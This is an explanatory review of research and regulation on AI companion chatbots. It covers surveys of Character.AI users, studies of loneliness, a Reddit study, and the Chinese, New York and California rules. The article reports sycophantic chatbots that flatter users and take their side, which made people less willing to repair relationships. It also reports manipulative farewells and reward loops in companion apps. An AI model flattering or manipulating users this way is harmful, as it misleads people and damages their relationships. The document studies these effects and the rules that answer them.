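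### The same users a year later

Most of the same researchers then followed up with Character.AI users after about 12 months in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The first survey had 1,182 respondents and the second had 439. The study is the most direct attempt so far to test whether companions affect well-being by reducing human contact.

The test uses a mediation model, which splits an association into steps. The first step links chatbot use at the second survey to time spent with people. The next links time spent with people to well-being, while allowing for how well the person was doing a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association, the part that runs through human contact. For the intensity of chatbot use, the calculation is

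−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would score about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower on well-being as a result of seeing less of other people. The researchers repeated the calculation for two other measures of involvement.

| Measure at the second survey | Association with time spent with people | Association of that time with well-being | Indirect association | Remaining direct association with well-being |
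|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Less time with people accounts for less than a third of the association between intensity of chatbot use and lower well-being (0.024 of about 0.084). The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the link between chatbot use and lower well-being "mainly" to less time with people, because all three indirect associations (those through time with people) are statistically significant and none of the direct ones is. The direct association for intensity is too uncertain to count as significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the direct association was larger (−0.11) and significant, and human contact accounted for only about a sixth of the total.

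The weakest part of the study is its measure of human contact. Participants answered one question about how much time per day they had spent with people in person over the past week, with six options from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. This included conversations with coworkers but not phone calls to friends, so someone who moved from an office to working at home might seem to have replaced people with a chatbot. More importantly, the researchers asked this question only in the second survey. They found that heavier users spent less time with other people at that point, but they can't tell whether that time had decreased, as it would have if chatbots were displacing human contact.

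The well-being score is also likely to have some link to human contact because three of its six items concern loneliness, belonging and social support. People who spend more time with others would probably score better on all three.

The year between the surveys is only limited help in separating cause from effect, because the model uses second-survey data for chatbot use, human contact and well-being. Use at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. When the researchers replaced later use with simulated values closer to earlier use, the association with well-being stayed negative but weakened. This would be expected if current unhappiness drove some of the current use, but also if only recent use affected well-being.

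Many participants also didn't take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who took it had reported lower well-being and less intensive use in the first survey than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for such differences, but they couldn't correct for traits they hadn't measured.

The study does show well how involvement develops. Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, about a quarter (108) had stopped using the chatbots altogether. Intensive users were the most likely to keep using them. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots as companions rose from 173 to 217. Zhang and colleagues point out that if these people do withdraw from others, their friends and families lose company too.

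*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), published in *Psychological Science*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. This gives better evidence of whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

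People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The second finding depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling more disconnected. Elizabeth Dunn explains that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves and changes slowly. The isolation result may also be partly due to chance, since the researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

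Folk and Dunn tracked changes in feelings, and Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with people, but neither study measured how that time changed. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, suggestive evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, and little evidence that this happens because chatbots take time away from friends.

### Does affirmation make people worse at relationships?

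Experiments can test the claim about skill more easily, because a single conversation may be enough to change how someone approaches a quarrel. Myra Cheng and colleagues published such experiments in *Science* in March 2026, using sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and take their side. People who discussed a conflict with one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more eager to use it again.

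Because the researchers controlled which replies people saw, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any survey of companion users. But it concerns people's intentions about a particular conflict, and someone who doesn't feel like apologizing today may do so next week. For users to lose skill lastingly, the effect would have to build up over months and spread to conflicts they never discussed with a chatbot. Companions seem well suited to cause such a loss, because users often tell them about their relationships, but short experiments can't establish that they do.

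Chatbots can also help people have difficult conversations with each other. In another experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest used an AI for something irrelevant. Those who practiced were more likely to go on to have the conversation, and the AI's overly positive manner didn't affect how they rated the actual conversation. The effect of a supportive chatbot may therefore depend on whether it helps the user prepare to talk to someone or gives them reasons not to.

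### What users report

Users' own accounts are more positive than the gloomier studies. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members, most of whose AI partners ran on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model classified 12.2% of the posts as reporting reduced loneliness, 25.4% as reporting a clear net benefit to the person's life, and 3.0% as reporting net harm. Only 4.3% mentioned avoidance of real relationships.

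Some posts describe AI companions increasing users' contact with other people. A user with borderline personality disorder found conversations with people exhausting because of a constant fear of rejection. Talking to an AI called Solin was restful, and the user spent the saved energy "talking more to my human friends". Other posts describe something closer to competition. One user was torn between a boyfriend and an AI named Cipher, and worried that leaving Cipher would break his heart.

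The percentages are weak evidence of how common displacement is. Reddit's software supplied only the top-ranked posts, and members of a community that supports AI relationships are unlikely to vote for stories of regret. People harmed by their companion may have left or never joined. The percentages also count posts rather than people, and someone who shares a picture of an AI boyfriend has no reason to mention friends they no longer see. These limits probably make harm look rarer than it is, although the community may also attract unusually devoted users, which would raise the figure for avoidance. When the researchers had a second language model sort the posts, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's.

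Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that 72.1% of users were single and conclude that the technology mainly serves people without human relationships. But single people have friends and families, and the figure doesn't show whether users were single before they met their AI partner.

### Who benefits and who is at risk?

Zhang Qiyang and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI companions benefit people who are already well connected and put isolated people at risk. This is plausible, since someone with plenty of friends can enjoy an AI companion without relying on it. If they are right, using AI for companionship should be associated with lower well-being mainly among people with small social networks.

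The Character.AI survey doesn't show that pattern. The association between companionship use and well-being was much the same whatever the size of a person's network, and a further test suggested that any difference was too small to matter. General chatbot use showed the opposite pattern, with heavy use more positively associated with well-being among people with small networks (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average) than among those with large ones (about 0.14 at one above). Zhang Yutong and colleagues, who ran the survey, interpret the same numbers as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends, and the data are consistent with both interpretations.

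The argument may still be right about who would be harmed. Isolated people are somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship, so if such use is harmful, a larger share of them will be exposed to it, even if the risk is the same for every user. But they also have the most to gain. Dunn notes that companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults than to students, who have many chances to meet people, but that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help the severely lonely. The most useful next experiment would repeat the UBC trial with people who have hardly anyone to text.

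## What rules and design limits apply to AI companions?

### China's Interim Measures

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued China's first rules specifically for AI companions. The Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services took effect on 15 July. They apply to AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to give the public in China "sustained emotional interaction". According to the full translation by City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, Article 2 exempts customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research tools only if they involve no such interaction. A homework helper that users come to confide in could therefore fall under the rules. The Measures don't specify how much emotional interaction counts as sustained.

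Article 8 of China's AI companion rules prohibits providers from pandering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. English versions differ on whether a violation requires both dependence and damaged relationships. CNA's *'Like my lover'* (2026) joins the two with "and", while Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) treats them as alternatives. City-Yuwa's translation supports CNA's reading. If that reading is right, regulators would have to show that a companion had harmed someone's relationships, which researchers have struggled to do.

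Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A companion that unintentionally draws people away from their friends would not breach this ban. Few companies would write down such a goal, but regulators could infer one from what a company measures and rewards. Article 10 also requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.

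Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for anyone under 18, but adults may still have AI partners. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other service the Measures cover. Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode with options such as time limits and reality reminders.

Article 18 requires providers to tell all users clearly that they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also remind anyone who uses a service continuously, every two hours, how long they have been using it. If users show signs of excessive dependence, providers must also show them a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*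 describe the two-hour reminder as only for dependent users, but Article 18 does not limit it to them.

Under Article 19, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by on-screen control, voice command or keyword, and may not prolong the conversation. This seems to prohibit the manipulative farewells researchers have found in companion apps, if typing "goodbye" counts as asking to leave.

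Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 30 lets regulators issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. The threat of a shutdown matters far more than the fine to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

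### What changed from the draft

The December 2025 draft covered any product that imitated a human and interacted emotionally with people. The final version added the word "sustained" and the list of exemptions. It is stricter about children than the draft, which would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent.

The final version is more permissive than the draft for older people. As Xin notes, the draft banned services that simulated an elderly user's relatives, but regulators removed the ban. An 80-year-old widow may therefore talk to an imitation of her late husband. Providers need only give older users guidance, warn them of risks and respond to their requests for help.

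The final rules weakened other duties too. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly said they intended to commit suicide. The final Article 13 requires providers to intervene with "necessary measures", such as offering help, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Under the draft, providers had to remind users to pause after two hours, but now they have to remind them to watch the time. The draft also barred companies from training models on users' conversations without separate consent, whereas the final ban covers only conversations that contain sensitive personal information. Companies can therefore more freely use ordinary chats to make a companion more appealing.

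### What companies did

China's largest chatbot companies went further than the Measures required and removed custom companions for adults as well. Tencent withdrew the feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. Wency Chen (2026) describes the notices that followed in *Are we human?*, a report for the South China Morning Post. ByteDance's Doubao announced on 3 July that its custom characters would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". A day later, Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable humanlike and user-created characters on 10 July and that users would then lose access to their past conversations. Article 20 of the Measures requires providers to give notice, where possible, before ending a service, but sets no minimum period.

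ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and gave them until 15 October to move their data. This suggests that the company wanted to keep companionship and the duties that come with it separate from its main assistant. Just Security reports that Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. But the app's privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification, and children can register with an adult's phone or ID number.

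Many users were distraught. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) interviewed another woman, who had modeled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend. Over the course of 35,000 messages, she became addicted to the chats, which made her cling to the past. She seems to be the kind of user the rules were meant to protect, but after the shutdown she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her ex elsewhere. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters.

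### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to tell at least some users that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, but neither bans companies from making users dependent.

| | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is an AI | All users | All users, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) | Known minors, and anyone else if a reasonable person could be misled |
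| Repeated reminders | Time reminder every two hours; AI notice for users who seem dependent | AI notice every three hours | AI notice and suggested break every three hours, for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Detect the risk and refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services; publish the protocol; report yearly from July 2027 |
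| Inducing dependence | Banned | No rule | No rule |
| Extra limits for minors | No virtual partners or relatives | None | Safeguards against sexually explicit content |
| Enforcement | Regulators can fine a provider or stop its service | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a reminder that the user "is not communicating with a human". California's rule for adults is much narrower because it applies only when the user would be misled into thinking the companion is human. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend is unlikely to be misled, so the company may never have to remind him.

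California's definition of a companion chatbot is broad, however. It covers humanlike systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship over several interactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. California therefore has much the same difficulty as China with general-purpose assistants that some people treat as friends.

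A violation lasting three days could cost a company more in New York than the largest fine under China's Measures, contrary to the common picture of a strict China and a lenient America. But Chinese regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check that they have done so. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though the rules are intended to prevent it. Assessors would have to infer dependence from figures such as how long people use the service.

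### The clause California dropped

California nearly restricted engagement techniques too. State senator Steve Padilla's original bill, introduced in January 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging minors to use the service more or rewarding them at unpredictable intervals, which is also what keeps people playing slot machines.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators later removed the clause. Xin attributes the removal to this objection, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* also lists industry groups among the opponents, so the foundation's argument may not have been decisive. The California Legislature's *SB 243* shows that the Assembly also cut a requirement for independent audits and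 exempted some products.

The foundation was right that the evidence of addiction was weak, and it still is. Weak evidence is a better reason to avoid treating heavy users as addicts than to leave unpredictable rewards unrestricted, because a legislature can ban a manipulative sales technique without showing that its victims have a disorder. Xin adds a legal obstacle, since American courts have treated computer code and some algorithmic decisions by platforms as protected speech.

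Other states have since taken up the idea. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, restrict reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment when the user is a minor. California has also considered *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), which concerns children's safety, and *SB 300* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), which would strengthen SB 243. Both bills had passed the Senate without opposition when they reached the committee in July 2026. In New York, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) would ban chatbot features considered unsafe for minors.

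The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots. Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the order cannot override those laws as an act of Congress could, so state laws on companions remain in force unless a court strikes them down.

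### Do China and the US protect different things?

Xin argues that American and Chinese rules on AI companions assume different kinds of users. The American laws treat the user as a rational individual who can decide how close to get to an AI once the company has disclosed what it is, and they intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese rules treat the user as part of a network of family and social ties, which the state protects along with the person. Xin calls the American approach procedural defence and the Chinese one active regulation.

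The text of the Chinese rules gives this thesis considerable support. The rules ban making the replacement of social interaction a goal, and neither the New York nor the California law has a similar provision. They also require calling an emergency contact, which involves the user's family or friends, whereas the American laws require referring the user to a hotline.

But Xin's comparison rests mainly on the draft and covers the later changes only in a few notes. The final version dropped some of the provisions that best support the thesis, such as the ban on simulating older users' relatives. The Measures also protect more than relationships. The first category of content that Article 8 prohibits includes threats to national security and violations of "socialist core values", so a companion could break the rules without harming its user's friendships.

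The American half of Xin's thesis has problems too. California's original bill would have restricted techniques that encourage minors to keep chatting, and Oregon and Washington have now passed such restrictions. Lobbying and constitutional law may better explain why California's law lacks them than a belief that users are rational. Xin's description still fits the rules for adults, since a company that discloses what its product is and follows the suicide protocol remains largely free to make it hard to leave.

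Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) also criticize the final Measures. They argue that the definitions need work, that it is unclear which companies have which duties, and that the Measures identify vulnerable users only by age. They propose listing examples of covered services, separating the duties of direct and indirect providers, and considering users' mental state. The current age-based protections would not have covered the woman who copied her ex-boyfriend. Yet a company can judge someone's mental state only by examining very private conversations, and a mistaken judgment could deprive a stable adult of a companion they enjoy.

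### Matching safeguards to the user

Babu and colleagues propose distinguishing low, medium and high risk. Basing these levels on how a person uses a companion could be somewhat less crude than setting age limits. Nora, a hypothetical 45-year-old accountant, has just moved to a new city. At first she chats with an AI companion for 20 minutes in the evening and spends her weekends meeting people. Her risk is low, so clear disclosure and an easy way to leave are probably enough.

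By spring she chats for three hours a night and turns down invitations because she finds the companion easier to be with. This might count as medium risk. The companion could stop sending her attention-seeking messages and help her prepare for a dinner she is nervous about. By autumn she sleeps badly, has stopped answering her sister's calls and says she could not live without the companion. At this high level of risk, she needs help from a person, and suddenly deleting the companion could make things worse.

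New York's and California's laws would help Nora mainly by requiring disclosure at the start that she is talking to an AI and a referral to crisis services if she expresses suicidal thoughts. China's Measures also address dependence that falls short of a crisis, but the provider would first have to recognize it. Using the companion three hours a night is not enough to show dependence, because someone with the same habit might still see friends every weekend.

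Nora has always known that her companion is an AI, so a reminder gives her no new information. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York lawmaker Alex Bores defends reminders by arguing that even people who know they are talking to an AI start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts attachment as it forms. This is plausible, but many users have grieved for companions they always knew were artificial. The experiment in which an AI created more closeness when labeled as human doesn't show whether reminders work either, because it changed what people believed about their partner instead of repeating what they already knew.

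China's two-hour reminder may be more useful to Nora than a notice that she is talking to an AI, because she already knows that but could easily have lost track of the time. To test whether the AI notice itself helps, researchers could show it to some regular users and show others an equally disruptive message about the time. If both groups cut back equally, the benefit would come from the interruption, and companies could leave out the AI notice.
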